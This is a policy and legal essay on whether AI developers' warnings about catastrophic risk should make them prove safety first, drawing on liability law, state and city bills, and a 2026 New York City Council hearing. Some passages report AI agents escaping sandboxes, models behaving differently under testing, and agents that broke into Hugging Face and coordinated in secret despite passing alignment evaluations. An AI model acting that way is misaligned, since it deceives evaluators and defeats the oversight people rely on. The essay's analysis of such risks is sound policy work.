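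LeCun's statements on existential risk have varied. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (November 2025 edition) records that he called fears of it "complete B.S." while he was at Meta. In September 2026, Axios quoted his milder view that doom was a lot less likely than nuclear holocaust, which leaves room for a small risk. Three weeks later, he again had no concerns at all.

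The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the hardest company to interpret. According to the July 2025 edition, neither the company nor its leadership discussed extreme risks. The same entry cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek "not to engage with the media without approval". Outsiders therefore can't infer from its silence that its researchers think AI is safe.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, has tracked these positions through several editions. The table compares the July 2025 edition with the latest. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the latest edition on 3 June 2026, so that edition does not cover the warnings of that autumn.

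| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warns regularly | Warns more sharply, but has loosened its own commitments |
| OpenAI | Sometimes warns, in a more optimistic tone than before | Much the same |
| Google DeepMind | Its leaders warn, but Google's do not | Much the same |
| Meta | Rarely discusses extreme risk, and its leaders play it down | Discusses it more |
| xAI | Company silent, but Musk warns | The same |
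| DeepSeek | Silent | A few staff have begun to speak |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Company silent, but its leaders warn | The same |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not covered | Rarely discusses it |
| Mistral | Not covered | Dismisses it |

Meta's position on catastrophic risk changed after the company reorganised its AI leadership in 2025. Shortly before he joined, Alexandr Wang, who now runs its superintelligence laboratory, wrote that superintelligence was "inescapably a matter of national security" and could help rogue groups make biological weapons. Meta's updated safety framework also covers more catastrophic risks than before. Critics who still treat Meta as the industry's leading sceptic are relying on old statements or on statements by people who have since left.

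Concern about these risks extends beyond American developers. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. This would make halting the default until safety is shown, a stricter burden of proof than anything Amodei has proposed. However, Zhang signed as an individual, and Z.ai doesn't mention extreme risks in its corporate communications.

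The indicator rewards companies for warning often, specifically and prominently, so a developer that has studied the danger and thinks it is tiny will score badly. In July 2026 Mistral and DeepSeek both got a D- for information sharing as a whole, a category with ten indicators, although Mensch argues his case in public and DeepSeek's chief executive rarely speaks. The grade is therefore a poor guide to which companies are hiding something. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several of the seven reviewers are worried about advanced AI.

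### What one company's warning means for another

One company's statement is generally not an admission by its competitor, unless the speaker was the competitor's agent or co-conspirator. If several developers had secretly agreed to play down a danger, a message one of them sent to carry out the plan could be evidence against all of them. Public warnings would work against such a plan, so the exception for conspirators is unlikely to help anyone use Amodei's essays against Mistral.

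A plaintiff might still use the essays to show that Mistral had notice of the concern. Mensch could hardly deny hearing the warnings, since he has publicly called them a distraction.

Product liability law goes further, because it can hold a manufacturer responsible for what it should have known. The leading American case is *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969, developed two diseases from the dust, and died before his case came to trial. The manufacturers argued that nobody knew of the danger to insulation workers until the 1960s. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict against them. It ruled that a manufacturer must have "the knowledge and skill of an expert", keep up with scientific discoveries, and test its product as thoroughly as the danger requires. It may not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry". There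 was evidence that none of the companies had ever tested how its insulation affected the workers who installed it.

*Borel* would cover documented facts much better than forecasts if a court applied it to an AI developer that has never warned anyone. Any competent expert now knows that agents have escaped from sandboxes and that some models behave differently when they detect signs of testing. A developer whose agent escaped and damaged a hospital's computers could not plead ignorance on the ground that only other companies had published those findings. It could probably still argue that it had no duty to foresee human extinction. Experts disagree about AI catastrophe, and the developer could call LeCun as a witness, whereas doctors had been describing asbestos disease in workers for decades.

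The duty to test matters more than the duty to know, because it also applies to developers who sincerely doubt the risk. If Mensch believes that language models can't help anyone make a biological weapon, *Borel* suggests that Mistral should still test whether they can. But *Borel* concerns warnings to a product's users, and courts apply it only after an injury, so it can't make a developer prove that a model is safe before training it.

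A regulator can avoid these difficulties by basing the rule on what a model can do, which requires no admission from anyone. The European Union's AI Act comes fairly close. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. The EU's code of practice for such models lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Mistral, whose chief executive dismisses the existential warnings, signed the code in 2025 and so agreed to examine one of the main dangers behind those warnings. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act.

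Computing power is a crude measure of a model's ability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. A better rule would use computing power only to decide which developers must run tests, and use the results to decide what else they must do, regardless of how worried their leaders are.

### Why a company might learn to say nothing

Suppose instead that a legislature requires proof of safety only from companies that have publicly said their technology might cause a catastrophe. Candid spends a year trying to prove that its new model is safe. Doubter, whose model is just as dangerous, releases it at once and takes Candid's customers. Every other developer's lawyers would then advise against publicly acknowledging the risk. The public would lose an early source of information, and more people would be using models that nobody had checked.

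The law has faced a similar problem before. If a landlord repairs a broken stair after a tenant falls, the tenant may want to tell the jury that the repair proves the stair was dangerous. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect in a product or the need for a warning. The drafters reasoned that a careful person might make the repair even if the accident was nobody's fault, so the repair isn't much of an admission. They also didn't want to discourage people from making things safer.

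The rule has exceptions. For example, a plaintiff can use the repair to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The rule also protects repairs rather than statements, and it covers only measures taken after an injury, so it wouldn't protect a warning about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

California's Supreme Court doubted in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that manufacturers needed this encouragement. It reasoned that a company that sells thousands of vehicles will fix a dangerous part anyway, to avoid more injuries and lawsuits. The court therefore let plaintiffs in strict liability cases use the repair as evidence, though the federal rule no longer does. Its reasoning doesn't carry over to warnings about AI. A manufacturer that leaves a bad part in place will eventually face lawsuits, but a developer that keeps quiet about an uncertain danger may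 never face any consequences. There is therefore a stronger argument for protecting people who speak than for protecting people who make repairs.

Apology statutes protect speech more directly. Massachusetts passed the first in 1986, after a driver killed a state legislator's daughter and never apologised, reportedly because a court might have treated an apology as an admission. Most American states now have such a law, but many protect only expressions of sympathy. In California, an injured cyclist can't use a driver's "I'm sorry you're hurt" as evidence of fault, but can use "I'm sorry I didn't see the light." Colorado's law for doctors protects admissions of fault as well. An AI developer's risk estimate is more like an admission of fault than an expression of sympathy, so the narrower statutes would be little use as a model.

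These laws may also achieve less than their sponsors hoped. In a 2019 study of malpractice claims, Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found that apology laws didn't reduce doctors' risk of liability, and that doctors who don't perform surgery became more likely to be sued. An apology may alert a patient that something went wrong, even if the patient's lawyer can't mention it in court. A developer's warning could similarly attract plaintiffs and regulators, even if nobody could use it as evidence.

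American road safety law is a closer parallel, because it concerns lists of dangers drawn up before an accident. Congress offered states money to fix dangerous roads if they surveyed their roads and identified the worst places. States worried that injured drivers would use the surveys to sue them. In 1987 Congress barred plaintiffs from using the surveys as evidence, and the US Supreme Court upheld the protection in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Plaintiffs can still use information that an agency gathered for other purposes, such as a police report on an earlier crash.

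Whistleblower laws protect individual employees, not their employers. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers' staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a manager. Hubinger would probably qualify, but Coxon worked on pretraining and might not have. The law would not have protected either person's posts on X, because it does not cover public statements.

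### Whether it is happening in AI

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes another phrase from the prospectus, "disproportionately or selectively targeted". Anthropic, or at least its legal team, therefore believes that its public positions expose it to treatment that its competitors may escape. But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves, and Anthropic's prospectus doesn't show that a regulator has ever punished it for predicting a catastrophe.

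The company's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that developers can be penalized for speaking. In August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models, so it was about the company's conditions of sale and not its warnings about extinction. Other developers may still have noticed what happened to a company that took a public stand on safety.

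Companies show signs of caution in how they word things. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic's prospectus raises existential risk in the passive voice, without naming anyone who holds the fear. OpenAI's tone softened too. Altman asked the US Senate for licensing in 2023, but in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may have feared that his words would be used against him, but a change of government in Washington or a real change of mind could also explain the shift.

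Companies have also become less willing to make specific promises, which critics can quote as easily as warnings. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some cited competition, which is probably more important here than the fear of being quoted.

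The same report criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Such agreements can keep former employees quiet whether or not anyone uses warnings against companies. A law limiting them would probably do more to encourage candour than a new rule of evidence.

So far, the companies that warn have mostly kept warning. Four nonprofits quoted their leaders at length in a lawsuit on 12 November 2026. Eighteen days later, OpenAI published its most official warning yet, and Amodei published the second part of his essay. Political Wire cites an Axios report that Anthropic had no plans to change its behaviour. Meta and DeepSeek had become more talkative by mid-2026. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a warning that a lawyer talked an executive out of giving leaves no public trace. The incentive to stay silent clearly exists, but nobody has shown that it has had much effect.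 The effect might appear only after a court or legislature imposes a burden on a company because of what its leaders said.

### Uniform duties or compulsory disclosure

One remedy is to give every developer of similarly capable models the same duties. Companies that kept quiet about the risks, or doubted them, would then have to run the same tests as those that gave warnings, so staying silent would give them no advantage over competitors. Developers as a group might still prefer that nobody gave warnings, because warnings make strict laws more likely to pass. But each company would have much less to lose by speaking.

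A rule that required proof of safety before release would demand more certainty from an open-weight developer like Mistral than from OpenAI, even with the same threshold. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a dangerous fault or withdraw the model, but a developer can't recover weights that people have already downloaded. Mistral objected to the July 2026 index on similar grounds, telling Axios that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also described "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone as a risk in itself. That is a good argument for having a public regulator decide, although Mistral's customers would still be able to remove safeguards.

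Under a national rule, American or European regulators can set conditions for DeepSeek or Alibaba to do business in their markets, but they can't supervise a training run in Hangzhou. American and European developers will complain that they alone bear the burden, and the complaint will be partly justified until China adopts a similar rule.

The other remedy is to make every developer disclose what its senior staff privately believe. This could go in the second kind of prospectus that Chakravorti wants; he points out that investors got the first kind after the railway manias. To be useful, the disclosure would have to be more precise than most of the percentages now quoted. It could require each company to give a probability that AI will kill more than a billion people within ten years, say how much of that risk comes from its own models, and show how far its senior staff disagree. A skeptic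 such as LeCun could enter zero, and readers could ask for his reasons. If all the companies had to publish on the same day, none would suffer for going first.

The obvious weakness is that people can write down any number they like. If a figure above 1% triggered expensive duties, a chief executive who believed 5% might well report 0.9%. Opinions about the future are hard to prove false, although internal messages could sometimes show that an executive didn't believe her own estimate. An outside organisation could instead survey the staff anonymously, which would make it harder for the company to understate the risk. Lawmakers should also keep the figure from triggering anything by itself, so that companies have less reason to understate it.

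A compulsory estimate might also be unconstitutional in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked much of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought the law probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express opinions on controversial questions. A law that made developers estimate the probability of human extinction would force them to give an opinion on a question at least as controversial. Courts accept compulsory disclosure of plain facts much more readily, so a law that required test results and incident logs would have a better chance of surviving.

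Lawmakers who did require estimates would need to decide how plaintiffs could use them. The road surveys suggest that the law could stop anyone from using a disclosed estimate to prove that the company was at fault, while leaving its emails and meeting notes available as usual. A company that published 10% would then be no worse off in court for having published it, but if its leaders had privately discussed 50%, those discussions would not be protected.

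Uniform duties are the better remedy, because they reduce the danger and work even on companies that sincerely believe there is none. Estimates would add a warning that the duties can't provide. If a developer's staff became much more worried from one year to the next, regulators would know to look more closely at what those people had seen.

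## How hearings and bills have used the warnings

On 16 May 2023 Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, read Altman his 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which he called "my biggest nightmare", and asked whether Altman shared that concern. The sentence was plainly about extinction, but Altman answered about jobs. He said he expected GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to automate some jobs entirely, and thought people would find better ones.

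The AI critic Gary Marcus, testifying beside Altman, didn't believe that employment was Altman's worst fear, and told the senators that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He still didn't mention extinction, although he signed the one-sentence statement about it two weeks later.

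Altman was much more specific about the remedy. Senator John Kennedy raised the possibility that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and asked each witness which rules they would make. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before wide release, and an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Senator Josh Hawley thought industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them, and asked why Congress shouldn't let people sue instead.

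A licence puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so Altman had conceded both the danger and a version of the rule that advocates want. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system that September. Two years later they introduced a bill that would have required developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced model, though it didn't require them to pass. Neither proposal became law.

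By then Altman had changed his position. On 8 May 2025 he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much it would hurt America in the AI race to follow the European Union and adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He didn't think self-regulation was enough, but he had become more afraid of policy that went too far.

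The two answers conflict a little less than they seem to, because Cruz had asked about a heavy system of prior approval, while Altman's 2023 proposal would have covered only the most capable models. Cruz's comparison was also inaccurate, since the EU doesn't require a regulator's approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman didn't tell Cruz that he still favoured one for the most powerful systems. He had withdrawn his support for licensing but not his warning, which a senator could still hold him to.

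### What findings can do

A warning read out at a hearing goes into the record but has no legal effect. A legislator who wants it in a statute can include it in the legislative findings, the opening statements of fact that explain the reasons for a bill's operative rules. Findings impose no duties. If a bill's findings warned of extinction but its rules only required developers to file a form once a year, a developer that filed the form would have complied.

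Courts use the findings in a law to interpret its unclear rules. At the start of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, Congress found that 43 million Americans had disabilities. Twin sisters with very poor eyesight sued United Airlines under the act after it refused to hire them as pilots. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled against them, partly because of that number. Far more than 43 million Americans need glasses, so the Court concluded that Congress hadn't meant to count people as disabled if they see well with glasses on. Congress removed the figure in 2008.

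Findings can also help a law survive a constitutional challenge, though they don't guarantee it. Congress gathered extensive evidence that violence against women damaged the national economy before it let victims sue their attackers in federal court, but the Supreme Court struck down that provision in *United States v. Morrison* (2000).

Legislative findings in an AI law might help a judge decide what "unreasonable risk" means. They would also be awkward for a developer that challenged the law, because it would have to explain why legislators were wrong to believe its own chief executive's warnings.

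### The data centre bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a draft dated 24 March 2026, relies more heavily on executives' words than any other federal bill. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes certain safeguards. Its first finding is that industry leaders and experts "have warned about catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI, followed by ten examples.

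| Person | What the draft attributes to him | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI and robots will replace all jobs; AI is like "summoning the demon" | Jobs, and an unspecified danger |
| Dario Amodei | Half of entry-level office jobs could go within five years; humanity may not be mature enough for such power | Jobs, and power |
| Demis Hassabis | The AI revolution will be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the industrial one | Speed of change |
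| Jeff Bezos | Plans to replace at least 600,000 Amazon warehouse workers with robots | Jobs |
| Bill Gates | People won't be needed "for most things" | Jobs |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI will do most office work within 12 to 18 months | Jobs |
| Jim Farley, Ford | AI will eliminate half of American office jobs | Jobs |
| Larry Ellison, Oracle | Constant recording will keep citizens on their best behaviour | Surveillance |
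| Geoffrey Hinton | A 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes us out | Extinction |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Is building a data centre the size of Manhattan | Electricity and land |

Six of the ten examples concern jobs. Zuckerberg's isn't a warning, and Ellison seems to have meant his as a benefit. The only estimate of the probability of extinction comes from Hinton, who doesn't run an AI company, so it isn't a concession by a developer. Sanders also gives the net worth of five of the men, which suggests that inequality concerned him at least as much as extinction.

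The draft omits stronger warnings that were available. Amodei had given his 25% estimate six months earlier, the heads of three developers had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Blumenthal had already read Altman's 2015 sentence into the Senate's records. Like Blumenthal at the 2023 hearing, Sanders mostly turned a fear about human survival into one about jobs, perhaps because voters understand losing a job more readily than losing control of a superintelligence.

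The second finding, a list of calls for regulation or a pause, is more useful to the argument about the burden of proof. It includes Musk's complaint in 2018 that a technology "far more dangerous than nukes" had no regulatory oversight, and Altman's 2023 appeal for coordination among developers. It also includes the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training, and the later call for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The signers of the later call accepted that safety should come first.

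But Hassabis and Amodei attached conditions to their support. According to the draft itself, Hassabis would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did too. The moratorium would begin in the United States whatever anyone else did, so either man could oppose it without contradicting himself.

To encourage other countries to pass comparable laws, the draft would ban the export of computer hardware for AI data centres to any country without them. Few if any countries have laws covering everything on Sanders's list, so the ban would probably stop most of these exports immediately.

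Under the operative text, one condition for ending the moratorium is that Congress pass a law requiring AI products to be shown safe before release. The federal government would review and approve products to make sure that they are "safe and effective" and don't threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". The phrase "safe and effective" comes from drug regulation. Products would stay off the market by default unless approved.

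However, that duty would come from a later law. When the moratorium took effect, a developer with enough computing power in its existing data centres could train and release a new model without showing anything to anyone. Even the later law would only need to cover products before their release, so a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

Federal review wouldn't be enough to end the moratorium either. Congress would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth, protect household electricity bills and the climate, let local communities reject data centres, end subsidies for them, and secure union jobs. A senator worried only about catastrophe would have to accept all of these conditions. A later Congress could ignore them, though, because it could repeal the moratorium by an ordinary vote.

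### From a moratorium to a ban

The second bill dropped most of the economic programme. Sanders and Casar's September 2026 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

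For superintelligence, this goes beyond a burden of proof, since developers could not get permission no matter how much evidence they had. For other advanced models, the default is to halt, but only until the agency is running. After that, rules the agency hasn't written would determine what happens to a model with unclear test results.

The definition would also cause trouble because it covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to. Models already on sale arguably meet that description, and a court might have to decide whether the bill required the government to destroy them. The second part, which covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to what Altman and Amodei have warned about.

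The sponsors' one-page summary doesn't quote any executives. The sponsors didn't need such quotes, because a legislature can ban something dangerous without its makers' agreement. By September the warnings were also on the front pages, so there was less reason to repeat them in a bill.

### What the states enacted

State legislators have made more progress with less demanding bills. The findings in California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, name no executive and give no probability. In them, the legislature praises the state's AI industry, then expresses "concern" that advanced systems built without reasonable precaution could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks or loss of control. It relies heavily on a report by experts the governor had appointed. It also notes that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report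 enough.

The law mostly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, report on new models at release, and tell the state about serious incidents, but no official has to approve a model. The law therefore requires other companies to do what the better ones were already doing. The companies' published practices influenced the text more visibly than their leaders' fears did.

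One clause applies directly to warnings and reassurances. It bars a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company told the public that the risk from a new model was negligible while its managers thought it was serious, the state could use this clause against the company. The clause probably would not cover a chief executive's rough guess about the risk from the whole industry.

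California and New York both considered stronger requirements. The first version of California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, and to accept further safeguards if it couldn't. The version that reached the governor barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to the one California had enacted. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

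Even the stronger versions would have left most of the burden on the state. To punish a developer for releasing a model, a prosecutor would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, so a model whose dangers nobody could measure would probably have reached the public.

### The New York City Council hearing

The most direct attempt to make companies answer for the warnings was a New York City Council hearing at City Hall on 5 October 2026. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, had introduced a package of AI bills and called the Council's first Committee of the Whole since 2022, a hearing for all 51 members. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers and a length of just over ten hours. A week before the hearing, the Council had announced that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would testify under oath.

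*New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Altman and other company heads were invited, but the companies sent staff. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, names them as Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, and three policy officials: Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Shane Cahill of Meta and Alice Friend of Google. Musk's company, SpaceXAI, did not attend despite a subpoena. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Menin planned to take the company to court.

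Three former insiders also testified. Jacob Coxon came voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner appeared remotely under subpoena. Coxon told the Council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. His estimate for loss of control is therefore above 50%, higher than any estimate from the head of a developer, but he gave no date and no probability for extinction. Turner again gave an estimate of about one in three, this time for an AI takeover.

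The witnesses' first-hand evidence was more useful to the Council than these estimates. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Coxon said he spent his last months at Anthropic trying to automate his own job. Coxon also said that AI wrote most of the code at these companies and that people no longer checked it very carefully. He knew both points from experience, and the Council could have asked the companies to confirm or deny them.

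Kokotajlo pointed out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", yet they coordinated in secret and OpenAI took days to find out. If he is right, a developer trying to show that a model is safe could honestly present good test results even if the model was about to do the same. He thought the industry was unusually likely to believe it had solved a safety problem when it had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later".

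Turner described how little influence an employee may have. Before he left Google DeepMind in June, he sent Hassabis 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, but Google signed the deal before the executives finished their review. The episode supports giving the final decision on safety to someone outside the company, though the dispute was over weapons and surveillance and so isn't evidence about extinction.

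Menin asked the four companies to quantify the risk from AI "in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Answering for OpenAI, Dwyer said "I don't know" and added that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Dwyer then said that developers should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that the models can be kept "under human control". Menin called the response "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage didn't matter and said that OpenAI was committed to safety.

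Meta's Cahill offered less, saying he didn't have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. Menin called the inability to quantify such serious risks "troubling at best". Stan reports that none of the four companies could put a number on the worst case. Graham told the Council that getting AI wrong would have real consequences for individuals, institutions and public trust, and that Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation". A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had put a number on things going really badly, and Graham's colleague Hubinger had done so in September. The hearing was a chance to find out whether Anthropic as a company agreed with either estimate.

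Menin was understandably frustrated, but she didn't specify an event, date or condition in her question. Dwyer, an OpenAI official testifying under oath, gave an answer more valuable than a percentage by accepting that developers should make a very strong case for human control before training a model. Advocates want the same rule at the same stage, and it doesn't depend on anyone's p(doom). The obvious follow-up was to ask who should judge whether the case was strong enough, and whether OpenAI would support a law that gave the decision to someone else.

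Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected public advocate, came closer to testing the companies when he asked which guardrail they would resist most, and why (New York City Public Advocate, *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS*, 2026). A company reveals more about its position by naming the rule it would fight than by saying it welcomes regulation.

### The city's bills

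The Council was considering ten bills. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta face 10 proposed NYC AI bills*, describes one that would fine a company $25,000 per instance for selling an AI model without outside validation or a switch that lets a human shut it down. Others would give whistleblowers a share of the fines, let individuals sue, make companies tell consumers more about their models' safety, and restrict deceptive deepfakes.

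The validation bill resembles a duty to show safety first, because the seller would need an outsider's approval before the sale. The burden would depend on the standard the validator used. The total fine would depend on what counts as an "instance". A single $25,000 fine is about twelve seconds of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but if every sale to a customer counted separately, 100,000 sales would bring $2.5 billion in fines. The bill regulates sales in only one city, so it couldn't stop a developer from training a dangerous model in Texas and using it there.

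All ten were still proposals on the day of the hearing. On 12 November the Council passed a ban on surveillance pricing, the practice of charging shoppers different prices based on their personal data, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction. Kim (2026) reports in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* that Menin presented the ban as a way to make the city more affordable. She did not appeal to catastrophic risk. The privacy group EPIC had urged the Council at the October hearing to address the harms AI was already doing to New Yorkers, and the pricing ban is the sort of law it had in mind.

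### The opposing response in Washington

President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" less than a month before the hearing, and at the end of September he signed an agreement on voluntary steps for AI companies. Izaguirre writes that the agreement largely lets the companies police themselves. A voluntary agreement has no burden of proof in the legal sense, because a company that can't show its model is safe can still release it without penalty.

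Trump never conceded that AI might kill everyone, so advocates can't hold him to the developers' concessions. To persuade his administration, they have to argue from evidence such as the Hugging Face attack.

Trump's administration had been moving away from binding safety rules since it took office. In January 2025 he revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The next month Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been less hostile to state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

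Competition with China is the administration's more serious argument. BKReader reports that a week before the New York hearing, Trump repeated that the two countries would compete on AI and not work together. Kokotajlo answered that the United States should stop its own companies from risking American lives even if China might later do something equally dangerous. His answer works if a less careful American programme is a large part of the danger, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be worse.

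### How often a warning has become a duty

No federal or state law enacted in the United States by early December 2026 requires a frontier developer to show that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably small before training or releasing a model, so none of the quoted warnings has led to such a requirement.

| Measure | What the developer would have to do first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, 2023 | Obtain a licence | Not enacted |
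| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Avoid releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Publish its safety plans and assessments | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | As passed, avoid releasing a model with an unreasonable risk; as amended, publish its safety plans | Signed, in force from January 2027 |
| Data centre moratorium, March 2026 | Obtain federal approval, under a later law | Not enacted |
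| Ban on superintelligence, September 2026 | Stop, then undergo model review | Not enacted |
| New York City's validation bill, 2026 | Obtain outside validation before a sale | Under consideration in October 2026 |
| Federal voluntary agreement, September 2026 | Nothing binding | Signed |

The warnings may still have helped the disclosure laws pass. Legislators in California and New York had heard them, and a rule that makes developers publish their safety plans is easier to defend when the developers say the danger is real. But the text of SB 53 doesn't show how much difference the warnings made.

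The lack of any success in so few attempts is also weak evidence that the argument can't work. Most of these bills failed or were scaled back for ordinary political reasons, including lobbying and fear of losing the industry to another state. The strongest warnings date from September 2026, less than three months before this count, and legislatures seldom pass a major law that quickly.

The legislators could also have made more use of the companies' words. A bill based on Dwyer's answer would not need a risk estimate. It could require a developer to make an extremely strong case for human control before training a more capable model, and name a public body to decide whether the developer had done so. The wording of that requirement could be almost the same as OpenAI's.
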